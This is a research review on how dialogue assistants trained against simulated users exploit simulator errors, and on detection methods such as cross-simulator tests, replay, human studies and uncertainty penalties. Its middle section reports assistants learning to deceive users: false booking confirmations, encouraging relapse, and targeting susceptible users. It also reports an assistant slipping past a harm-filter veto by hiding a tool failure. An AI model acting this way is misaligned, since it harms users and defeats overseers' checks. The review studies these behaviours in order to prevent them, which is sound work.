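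In this experiment the judges cannot be to blame, because *LOGIGEN* calculates the reward from a database. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the database after turn $t$ and the state it should end in, and $d_0$ the difference at the start. The agent's progress is

$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(d_t, d_0)}{d_0 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, progress rises from about 0 to 0.75. A successful action earns the change in $P_t$, and an attempt to break the shop's rules costs a fixed penalty.

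The agent therefore gets no reward for persuading a customer that an exchange has gone through when it hasn't. But it could still learn wording that makes the simulated customer reveal the details of the exchange too easily.

Further training lowered the agent's score with GPT-4.1, which is stronger evidence of exploitation than a low score alone would be. If the agent had only lacked variety in training, its score could have stopped rising without falling. Narrow practice could still explain the drop, though. Low-temperature simulated users may rarely give an unclear answer, so the agent could have lost the habit of checking what a customer meant. Transcripts could settle the question if they showed the agent relying more and more on wording that works only on DeepSeek-V3.2.

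*LOGIGEN* reports no repeated training runs for this experiment. Its main results are averages over four runs of the test, without repeating the training. The headline result, a 79.5% success rate for the 32-billion-parameter agent, may overstate how well the agent would do with other customers, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing.

GPT-4.1 is also an uncertain substitute for real customers. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. The best of their 31 simulators scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. An agent that works with two different models may still depend on behaviour that is common to both models but not found in people.

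Other experiments show that the choice of training simulator affects how well an agent performs with simulators it hasn't trained with. *Not Every User Says It All* describes a small trial in which two agents trained on retail tasks, one with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outperformed the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 8.8 for the larger. Each agent was trained once and tested on 34 tasks, and which training partner looked better depended on when training stopped.

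Phan and colleagues trained some agents with their purpose-built user simulator and others with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Across eight environments, the first group did better with all nine of the unfamiliar models that played users in the tests. This suggests that the first group learned something general, but it doesn't show whether the second group had exploited errors in how GPT-5.5 simulated users.

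### When real users have the same weakness

Even if simulated users react just as people would, an assistant can earn a high score by doing something that users reward but that harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training assistants on the ratings of simulated users.

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. In each round, the assistant held thousands of conversations with a language model that played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The assistant was updated using these examples, then began another round.

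There were four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour became common in all of them, within a few rounds:

- In therapy-like chats, the assistant learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs, gambling or violence.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, and the assistant learned to report a successful booking.
- When users were unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping their medication, it learned to play down the danger.
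- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view.

The assistant also learned to single out users who rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. In one version of the therapy-like chats, only 2% of users did so, and the assistant had notes on each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the others normal advice. In a further test, half the users were susceptible, and the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, which indicated whether the user was susceptible. The assistant learned to use the colour to decide whom to encourage.

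When the notes were absent and the opening messages revealed little or nothing about the user's type, the assistant used the next turn to work it out. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still cause harm if it is wrong about a small group. If the susceptible 2% existed only in the simulator, training would teach the same behaviour, and the assistant might then use it on real people who resemble them.

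### What a more accurate simulator would not fix

Suppose an assistant tells a simulated customer that a table is booked when the booking failed, and the simulated customer gives a high rating. A real customer, who can't see the failure either, would probably give the same rating, at least until arriving at the restaurant. The simulator has predicted the rating correctly, but the rating is a poor measure of whether the assistant helped.

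When users' ratings are the score, the sim-to-real gap $\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ is therefore only part of the problem. Let $B(\pi)$ be the real benefit to users, expressed on the same scale as the ratings. Then

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - B(\pi) = \left[\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right] + \left[J(\pi) - B(\pi)\right]$$

The second bracket is real users' misjudgement. Suppose simulated customers rate the false confirmation 9 out of 10 and real customers rate it 8, but it is worth only 1 to them. A perfect simulator would reduce the gap between rating and value from 8 points to 7. Checking the restaurant's booking system would remove the reward for lying.

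Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect such misjudgements from real people. Users like to hear that they are right, they rate a conversation before its consequences appear, and they don't see everything the assistant does. Some may even reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers did not test their assistants with real users, which would have been expensive and in some of these situations unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found similar effects with real people in less dangerous tasks.

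The experiment also contains simulator errors. In the conversations about risky choices, simulated users who took the risk consistently had a good experience and rated the assistant well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Some real people who skip a dose of medicine will feel better that day, but others will feel worse or regret it. More realistic consequences would weaken the incentive to give bad advice, but the assistant might still learn to give it to people likely to feel fine at first.

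This distinction matters when the simulator supplies the score as well as the messages. Naous and colleagues used their simulator's ratings as the reward. This worked as well as training with separate judges and took less than half the computation. Their largest simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from real conversations (1 would be perfect agreement). Even perfectly correlated ratings would reflect only how satisfied users appeared to be, including when that satisfaction rested on a false claim.

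### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour without giving up user ratings. First, they mixed in examples from two public safety datasets. This had little effect on the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The assistant still did better on standard safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and in some versions used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably.

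The reasons differed between tasks. According to a blog post about the experiments, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the filter caught most harmful replies in the therapy-like and political conversations, but among the remaining replies, slightly worse advice still earned higher ratings than better advice. The assistant learned to give worse advice, and eventually gave advice worse than any in its training examples. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost all of the therapy-like conversations.

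In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant got around it by discouraging users from booking when the tool failed. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the assistant agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass, without mentioning the failure. GPT-4o-mini let such replies through, perhaps because each looks like reasonable advice on its own.

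### Grading the evidence

None of these experiments directly shows simulator exploitation, because none gave real users the same high-scoring replies at the same points in the conversation. The grades below depend on who played the user in the test and whether the harmful behaviour is visible in the conversations.

| Experiment | User in the test | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, human study | People | Poor transfer from the fully prompted simulator; exploitation possible but not shown |
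| Suh and colleagues, unfamiliar simulators | Language models | Partial transfer, better explained by narrow practice |
| *LOGIGEN*, low temperature | Language models | Poor transfer; exploitation likely but not shown |
| *Not Every User Says It All* | Language models | Weak sign of poor transfer |
| Phan and colleagues | Language models | Neither; one simulator trained better agents than another |
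| Williams and colleagues, false bookings | Language models | Exploitation of something real users cannot see, and not of a simulator error |
| Williams and colleagues, risky choices | Language models | Exploitation, partly of an unrealistic assumption in the simulator |

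## How can exploitation be detected?

A developer can read transcripts, test the assistant with a simulator it did not train on, replay recorded conversations, or run a study with people, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Only the study with people measures the real score $J(\pi)$ directly, so the other tests mainly help a developer find suspicious behaviour early and decide what to try on people.

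### Reading transcripts for known tricks

A developer who suspects a trick can count how often it occurs. For the booking assistant, the developer would compare how often it mentions the "last room" before training, after training and in the recordings. A sharp rise shows that the behaviour is new, but not whether it is an exploit or a real improvement.

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues found this kind of exploitation in flight-booking assistants. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded conversations between people and four hand-designed systems, then trained an assistant with each model. All three assistants opened by asking for the departure city, destination, date and time at once. On average, they requested over 90% of the missing details in each turn, compared with 24–43% for the hand-designed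 systems. Real callers would probably answer only some of the questions or hang up, but none of the user models allowed for either response.

The developer can also try a suspected trick on the simulator directly. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The simulated user asked a question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who needs help can't supply it. GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61% of the time. UserLM-8B, which the researchers fine-tuned on WildChat, did so 6% of the time. An assistant that trains with GPT-4o as its user could therefore learn to ask the user for answers instead of providing them.

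These checks only find tricks that someone thinks to look for. Most would miss the assistant that discouraged a user from buying a film festival pass after its booking tool failed, because its reply reads like ordinary advice.

### Training with one simulator and testing with another

Schatzmann and colleagues also introduced cross-simulator evaluation. Their simplest user model was the 1997 table of probabilities, and their most sophisticated was Pietquin's, which included a goal and memory. They awarded 25 points for obtaining each of the four details and another 25 for confirming it, and subtracted 1 point for every system action.

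The assistant trained with the simple table scored 129.9 when tested with that table, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-designed system in the recordings. It scored only 62.9 when tested with Pietquin's model. The assistants trained with the better models still did well when tested with the simple table.

The transcripts explained the drop. In the recordings, a system might say "Flying to London. What day?" and the caller would reply. The simple table couldn't represent that the caller was answering the question, so its simulated caller also replied when the system said only "Flying to London." The assistant learned to make such statements without asking anything. Pietquin's simulated caller usually stayed silent after these statements, and the assistant lost a point for each attempt. This is a clear case of exploitation because the researchers identified both the error and the behaviour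 that relied on it, although they had no real callers to confirm it with.

Kreyssig and colleagues applied the method in 2018 to their neural simulator and an agenda-based one. They trained five assistants with each and tested them after 1,000 and 4,000 training conversations. The table shows average success rates:

| Training simulator | Training conversations | Tested with neural | Tested with agenda-based |
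|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1,000 | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Neural | 4,000 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| Agenda-based | 1,000 | 42.3% | 98.4% |
| Agenda-based | 4,000 | 45.5% | 99.5% |

With longer training, the assistants trained with the neural simulator improved with that simulator and got worse with the other one. This happened in all five runs, and Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the assistants had learned to exploit the neural simulator's shortcomings. *LOGIGEN*'s curves show a similar fall. A developer can watch for this pattern by testing saved versions of the assistant with a held-out simulator throughout training. But if the developer also uses the held-out simulator to choose which version to keep, the score from that simulator becomes too optimistic, and the final test needs a different simulator or people.

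Kreyssig and colleagues then tested four assistants with people, in 250 conversations each. From the assistants trained with each simulator, they chose the one that had done best with the neural simulator and the one that had done best with the agenda-based simulator. The two assistants chosen with the simulator they had not trained on succeeded 93.4% and 90.0% of the time, compared with 91.8% and 88.5% for the two chosen with their own training simulator. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The most successful assistant had trained for only 1,000 conversations.

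The size of the drop in an assistant's success rate when it is tested with a different simulator poorly predicts its performance with people. One assistant trained with the agenda-based simulator succeeded 71.5% of the time with the neural simulator but 90.0% of the time with people. Part of the difference arises because every goal in the human test was achievable, while some goals in simulation were not.

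### Six simulators and 600 testers

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, carried out a larger comparison on restaurant search. Three of their simulators used rules to decide what the user would say next, and three learned this from recordings. Within each group, the simulators put the decision into words in different ways. Ten volunteers read simulated conversations and rated the simulators from 1 to 5. The researchers trained one assistant with each simulator, tested it with all six, and had 100 people try each assistant. In the last column, a partly solved problem counts as half:

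| Training simulator | Volunteers' rating | Success with own simulator | Average success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 3.74 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 3.36 | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 4.01 | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
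| Learned end to end | 2.64 | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

An assistant's success with people has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with its success with its own simulator, compared with 0.83 for its average success with the other five simulators. Six assistants are too few for a precise estimate, but the held-out simulators clearly gave the better ranking here.

Tests with the rule-based simulators again underestimated some assistants. The assistant trained with the template-based learned simulator succeeded only 23–36% of the time with the three rule-based simulators, yet it solved 78.1% of people's problems. Shi and colleagues attribute the weakness of such assistants to a lack of practice, since the learned simulated users rarely asked whether anything else was available, while the rule-based ones often did. Such low scores therefore don't prove that an assistant has exploited errors in its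 training simulator.

### Errors that simulators share

A high score with an unfamiliar simulator can mislead too. The error of simulator $k$ consists of a part $c(\pi)$ that all the simulators share and a part $e_k(\pi)$ of its own:

$$\hat{J}_k(\pi) = J(\pi) + c(\pi) + e_k(\pi)$$

The difference between the scores with simulators 1 and 2 is $e_1(\pi) - e_2(\pi)$, and the shared error cancels out, however large it is. Suppose pressing customers to book succeeds 85% of the time with the training simulator, 80% with a held-out one and 45% with people. The developer sees a drop of only 5 points, although the two simulators overestimate its success rate by 40 and 35 points.

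In Schatzmann and colleagues' experiment, cross-simulator evaluation exposed the pointless confirmations but not the tendency to ask four questions at once, because all three user models were too cooperative.

Language models that play users are likely to share errors because their developers trained most of them to be helpful assistants. Naous and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on opening messages from prompted Llama and GPT models. The detector gave these messages an average probability of 0–3% of being human-written, compared with 80% for messages from UserLM-8B and 90% for those from real users. The prompted models also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had. An assistant that learns to rely on users continuing the conversation could therefore do well with all of these models.

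A held-out simulator is more informative if it differs in kind from the one used in training. For example, an assistant trained with a prompted simulator can be tested with a fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues included such pairs in their cross-simulator tests. However, two simulators fine-tuned on the same recordings share any gaps in those recordings.

### How far are simulators from people?

Zhou and colleagues built their index to measure this distance on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. It averages six scores. Four concern behaviour: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and reactions to errors. For a measure with value $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

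$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real users at five levels of difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real users gave the agent.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, at 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell furthest behind people in style, where it scored 45.1 and they scored 87.4. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% of the time with some simulators.

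Simulated ratings were also too high. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale two points wide, and its overall rating was higher than theirs by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

Because the behavioural scores compare averages over whole groups of conversations, a good index doesn't rule out an exploitable error.

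In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluations with simulated users rank assistants as people do. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing documents. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants. With a simple prompt for the simulated user, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user's knowledge or preferences and writing style raised these correlations to as much as 0.77 and 0.70.

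However, none of these nine assistants had trained with the simulator. A simulator can rank such assistants well and still overrate one that has learned to exploit its errors over 100,000 training conversations.

More realistic users can make a large difference to the measured score. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Not all of this drop comes from realism, so a harder simulator isn't necessarily more accurate. UserLM-8B revealed only 76.7% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and it more often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that agents did worse with UserLM-8B than with people, which they attribute to the model's difficulty in following complex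 role-playing instructions.

### Do realism scores predict the trained assistant?

There is little direct evidence on whether human ratings of a simulator predict how well it trains an assistant, and most of it is unfavourable. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the simulator that volunteers rated highest trained the second-worst assistant. Across all six simulators, the rank correlation between the volunteers' ratings and the problems the assistants solved for people was −0.09. The volunteers judged fluency, coherence and adherence to the goal, and a simulated user can have all of these without ever asking an awkward question.

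In Suh and colleagues' results, by contrast, each step that should make a simulator more realistic, from real opening messages to personas to fine-tuning, also produced a better assistant on WildBench. But the simulators differed in design, and the researchers didn't test whether a realism score would have predicted how the assistants ranked.

Realism scores can also conflict. UserLM-8B beat GPT-4o on all six of Naous and colleagues' tests of realism and robustness, but scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, where GPT-4o scored 71.2. The tests cover different situations. UserLM-8B learned from open-ended chats, while τ-bench, which Zhou and colleagues used, requires the user to follow a detailed customer script. Zhou and colleagues did not train assistants with their 31 simulators, so it remains unknown whether training with a higher-scoring simulator produces a better assistant.

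### When the test simulator assumes the old assistant

A simulator can also fail as a test because it was trained on conversations with a different assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common way of making simulators that a developer can steer. A language model reads each complete recorded conversation and labels it, for example "frustrated user" or "user who buys". The simulator then learns to write the user's messages given the label. But the label partly reflects what the assistant did later in the conversation.

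In one example, a shop assistant can recommend either of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The assistant in the recorded conversations recommended each equally often, so half the conversations are labelled "buys". If the developer draws the simulated customers' labels in that proportion, those customers buy 50% of the time whatever the assistant recommends. A new assistant that always recommends the good item therefore scores 50% instead of 80%. By the same reasoning, an assistant that had learned always to recommend the bad item would score 50% instead of 20%, and the test wouldn't reveal that it had learned a bad policy.

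Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on conversations about buying shoes. They trained simulators on people's conversations with nine assistants and evaluated them with four others. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message, while the standard labelled simulator wrote 25.4 and expressed negative sentiment more than twice as often. Across all four assistants, the variance in how much a simulated user wrote was 1.76 times the human value in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six or more turns.

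One remedy is to use only labels that were true before the conversation began, such as low patience. Another is to have the simulator update the user's state at each turn, using only what has happened so far. The developer can also give the simulator the new assistant's instructions. A simulator with both turn-by-turn updates and the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8 words per message to the terse assistant, and its variance stayed within 7% of the human value at every length.

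The profiles in *SimulatorArena* may have a similar weakness, because GPT-4o extracted them from the finished human conversations. A note that a student "struggles" with a concept may partly reflect the student's tutor.

### Replaying real conversations

Replay gives the assistant user messages from recorded conversations instead of simulated ones. But the recorded users were replying to the original system, so their messages may not fit what the assistant says. If the assistant asks about price where the original system asked about area, the next recorded message will still be "in the north, please".

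Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading this can be. They compared four systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants and similar services. The usual replay test checks whether the system's replies contain everything the recorded user requested, even if the conversation makes no sense:

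| System | Replay | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA | 94.8% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 25.9% | 55.3% |

LAVA had trained on the replay score. On that score it beat even the human operators in the recordings, who got 82.3%, but it did far worse with people. Across the four systems, the correlation between replay success and success with people is −0.46. The correlation between success with rule-based simulated users and success with people is 0.99, though AuGPT's large lead accounts for much of that.

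Lubis and colleagues propose a more careful form of replay. They train a critic, a network that estimates how likely a conversation is to succeed if the assistant takes over at a given point. Everything before that point comes from the recording, so the history makes sense. The critic's estimates correlated with human success at 0.76, but the critic still has to extrapolate what follows a reply unlike any in the data.

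Schatzmann and colleagues tried a different approach, which needs no generated replies. They measured how closely each recorded conversation followed the trained assistant's preferences, then checked whether conversations that followed them more closely earned higher scores. The correlation was 0.28 for the assistant trained with Pietquin's model and 0.16 for the one trained with the simple table. This ranking agreed with the cross-simulator results, but even the higher correlation accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores. The method also cannot detect a trick that never appears in the recordings.

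Recorded conversations can also test the simulator. In their later work on simulators that rate replies, Naous and colleagues stopped 4,000 WildChat conversations at a total of 9,484 points and had the simulator write the next message. They checked whether it criticized the assistant where the real user had. A simulator that leaves out many of these complaints is likely to reward bad replies.

### Studies with people

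Human evaluation is expensive, and people's ratings often disagree. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on 909 conversations and estimate that simulation costs less than 3% as much. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 41.9% of cases. In tutoring, the figure was 55.9%.

A general comparison needs nearly 1,500 conversations with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 65% to 60% at the 5% significance level. A study of one suspected trick can be much smaller if it gives people the suspicious reply at the same point in the conversation. For example, if pressing the user succeeds 85% of the time in simulation and 45% with people, about 20 simulated and 20 human conversations are enough. Cheap tests can make the human study affordable by showing which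 behaviour to try.

For broader claims, Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The developer can then check whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as in simulation. The result applies only to the versions tested, since further training can produce new ways of exploiting the simulator.

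Participants' reports of success also need checking. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successful. Some of these conversations probably failed because the benchmark can reject valid solutions. In others, participants may not have been able to see that the agent had changed the wrong order.

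## Do uncertainty penalties stop a policy from exploiting its model?

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward wherever the learned model seems unreliable, so the policy gains less by exploiting the model there. On simulated robots, penalties often made training more stable and improved the policy's score outside the learned model. But the penalty relies on an estimate of the model's error, so the policy can still exploit errors that the estimate misses. The developer also has to choose the penalty's size, which robot researchers have mostly done by testing the resulting policies in the real environment.

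### Subtracting disagreement from the reward

Suppose the developer of the booking assistant trains five simulators on the same recordings, each from different random starting values. Where the recordings contain many examples, the five learn much the same thing. Where examples are scarce, their predictions can differ widely. This ensemble disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The ratings below are invented:

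| Strategy | Success rate in each simulator | Average | Standard deviation | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| Pressing | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.136 | 0.45 |

The averages match the simulated success rates in the earlier example, so without a penalty training still settles on pressing. The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the standard deviation from each average, where $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, pressing still scores higher, at 0.714 to 0.706. With $\lambda = 2$, it scores lower, at 0.578 to 0.692. The two scores are equal when $\lambda$ is about 1.06, which is the difference in averages (0.13) divided by the difference in standard deviations (0.122).

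With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty ranks the two strategies correctly but doesn't make their scores accurate. The penalized score for pressing is 0.578, well above its real success rate of 0.45. Lowering the score to that rate would require a $\lambda$ of about 2.9.

If the five simulators had instead rated pressing at 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, the ratings for pressing and asking would have the same standard deviation, and pressing would score higher than asking at every $\lambda$. Like cross-simulator tests, the penalty does not detect an error that all the simulators share.

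### From model error to a guarantee

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed this idea into a method for offline model-based reinforcement learning. MOPO trains the policy inside the learned model, where action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error.

The justification starts with the effect of a single wrong prediction. Let $V^\pi(s')$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in the real environment from state $s'$ onwards. The model's error at $(s,a)$ then changes the expected future reward by

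$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{sim}}}\left[V^\pi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{real}}}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

which is positive where the model is too optimistic. Yu and colleagues show that the whole gap between simulated and real scores is a sum of such terms:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The proof uses rollouts that follow the model for the first $j$ steps and the real environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected total by one term of the sum. These changes add up to the difference in expected total between a fully real rollout and a fully simulated one.

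$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}$ averages over rollouts in the model, which the developer can generate freely. The limit that Wang and colleagues proved instead averages the error over conversations with real users, which the developer doesn't have during training.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but its absolute value can't exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is again the largest single reward. So $|G(s,a)|$ is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the $\ell_1$ distance between the model's prediction and the real distribution. Now suppose that $u$ satisfies the following condition for every state and action:

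$$u(s,a) \ge \left\|T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a) - T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right\|_1$$

Then, with $\lambda = \gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalized score $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ is never higher than the real score $J(\pi)$, whichever of the model's errors the policy finds.

The guarantee for the trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ follows in a few steps. Let $\varepsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ over a simulated rollout of $\pi$. For any other policy $\pi$,

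$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge \tilde{J}(\hat{\pi}) \ge \tilde{J}(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - \lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi) \ge J(\pi) - 2\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$$

The second inequality holds because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest penalized score. The last one holds because the model underrates $\pi$ by at most $\lambda\varepsilon_u(\pi)$. So the trained policy can be worse than any alternative by at most twice that alternative's total penalty. For the policy that produced the recordings, the model should be accurate and the total penalty small, so the trained policy shouldn't be much worse than that one.

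The weak point is the condition on $u$. Checking it would require the real dynamics, which the developer doesn't know. Yu and colleagues use a substitute that, as they say, has no theoretical guarantee:

1. Train seven neural networks on the recordings. Each predicts the next state and reward, along with a standard deviation for its own prediction. Keep the five that predict held-out recordings best.
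2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy act in the model for a few steps, usually one or five.
3. At each step, let a randomly chosen network generate the next state and reward.
4. Subtract $\lambda$ times the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts.
5. Update the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then return to step 2.

The theoretical $\lambda$ would be 99 for a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1. Yu and colleagues mostly tried 1 and 5. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the substitute for $u$ is on a different scale, but they show that the theory gives little help in choosing $\lambda$.

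### Ending the rollout instead

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. Whenever the policy tries an unknown pair, the rollout moves to a state called HALT and stays there, with a low reward at every further step.

In theory, a pair is known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be within a distance $\alpha$ of the real distribution. (Here the distance is half the $\ell_1$ distance.) If the starting states are the same in both, and the reward in HALT is $-R_{\max}$, the score with the cut-off, $J_p$, can exceed the real score only slightly:

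$$J_p(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

The policy's score in the model can fall short of its real score by the same amount plus $\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$, where $T$ is the number of steps before the policy first does something unknown in the real environment. The extra term is zero if the policy never does so and equals the full range of possible scores if it does so immediately.

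In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and measure the largest difference between any two of their predictions for a state-action pair. They treat the pair as unknown if this difference exceeds a threshold. In the booking example, the largest difference is 0.04 for asking and 0.38 for pressing, so any threshold between these values would end the simulated conversation as soon as the assistant presses.

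Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to situations close to the training data, while a cut-off does not. The advantage of a cut-off is that the policy cannot gain from going past the threshold, however large the rewards the model predicts there. The reward given after the cut-off also needs to be low. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a similar cut-off, sets it to zero. If a dialogue task penalises the assistant for every turn, a reward of zero could teach the policy to end conversations early to avoid further penalties.

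### What happened without the penalty?

Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same kind of training in a model without the cut-off. Policies trained without it at first did about as well as those from earlier offline methods. On three of the four robots, their real performance could then fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the policy over-exploiting the model. With the cut-off, real performance rose almost steadily, and the score inside the model never substantially exceeded it. The comparison is close to a direct test of whether pessimism prevents exploitation, because it follows both scores throughout training.

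Yu and colleagues varied only the penalty. Two of their tasks used recordings of a robot learning the task itself. In the other two, the recorded robot had learned something different: a two-legged "half-cheetah" that had learned to run now had to jump as well, and a four-legged "ant" that had run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The scores are total rewards in the real environment, with the spread between training runs:

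| Penalty | Half-cheetah, same task | Walker, same task | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6409 ± 429 | 1421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 6406 ± 35 | 1916 ± 611 | 4017 ± 144 | 2531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6449 ± 115 | 1924 ± 752 | 3577 ± 461 | 2256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6984 ± 148 | – | 3819 ± 136 | – |

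The penalties helped most where the policy had to leave the recorded behaviour. On the half-cheetah's original task, they made the score less variable but didn't raise its average. A penalty based on the true error did raise the average, so the model's errors were lowering the score there, and penalties based on the two error estimates didn't prevent this. The gain on the jumping task is hard to measure because the scores of runs without a penalty varied enormously. MBPO, the older method that MOPO builds on, also has no penalty and averaged 2971 on that task.

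There was also a limit to how far the policy could go beyond the data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO averaged 841, less than half the best recorded score of 1954. At 90 degrees it averaged −503.

### Which measures track the model's real errors?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how closely the available uncertainty measures follow the model's true error. In one test, they trained models on one set of recordings and checked their predictions on recordings from other policies. To test exploitation itself, they trained policies without a penalty and selected the five whose predicted score most exceeded their real score. They then replayed these policies' simulated actions in the real environment and compared each predicted next state with the actual one.

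The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true error:

| Measure | Other recordings, half-cheetah | Other recordings, hopper | Exploiting policies, half-cheetah | Exploiting policies, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
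| Disagreement over how likely a sampled next state is | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
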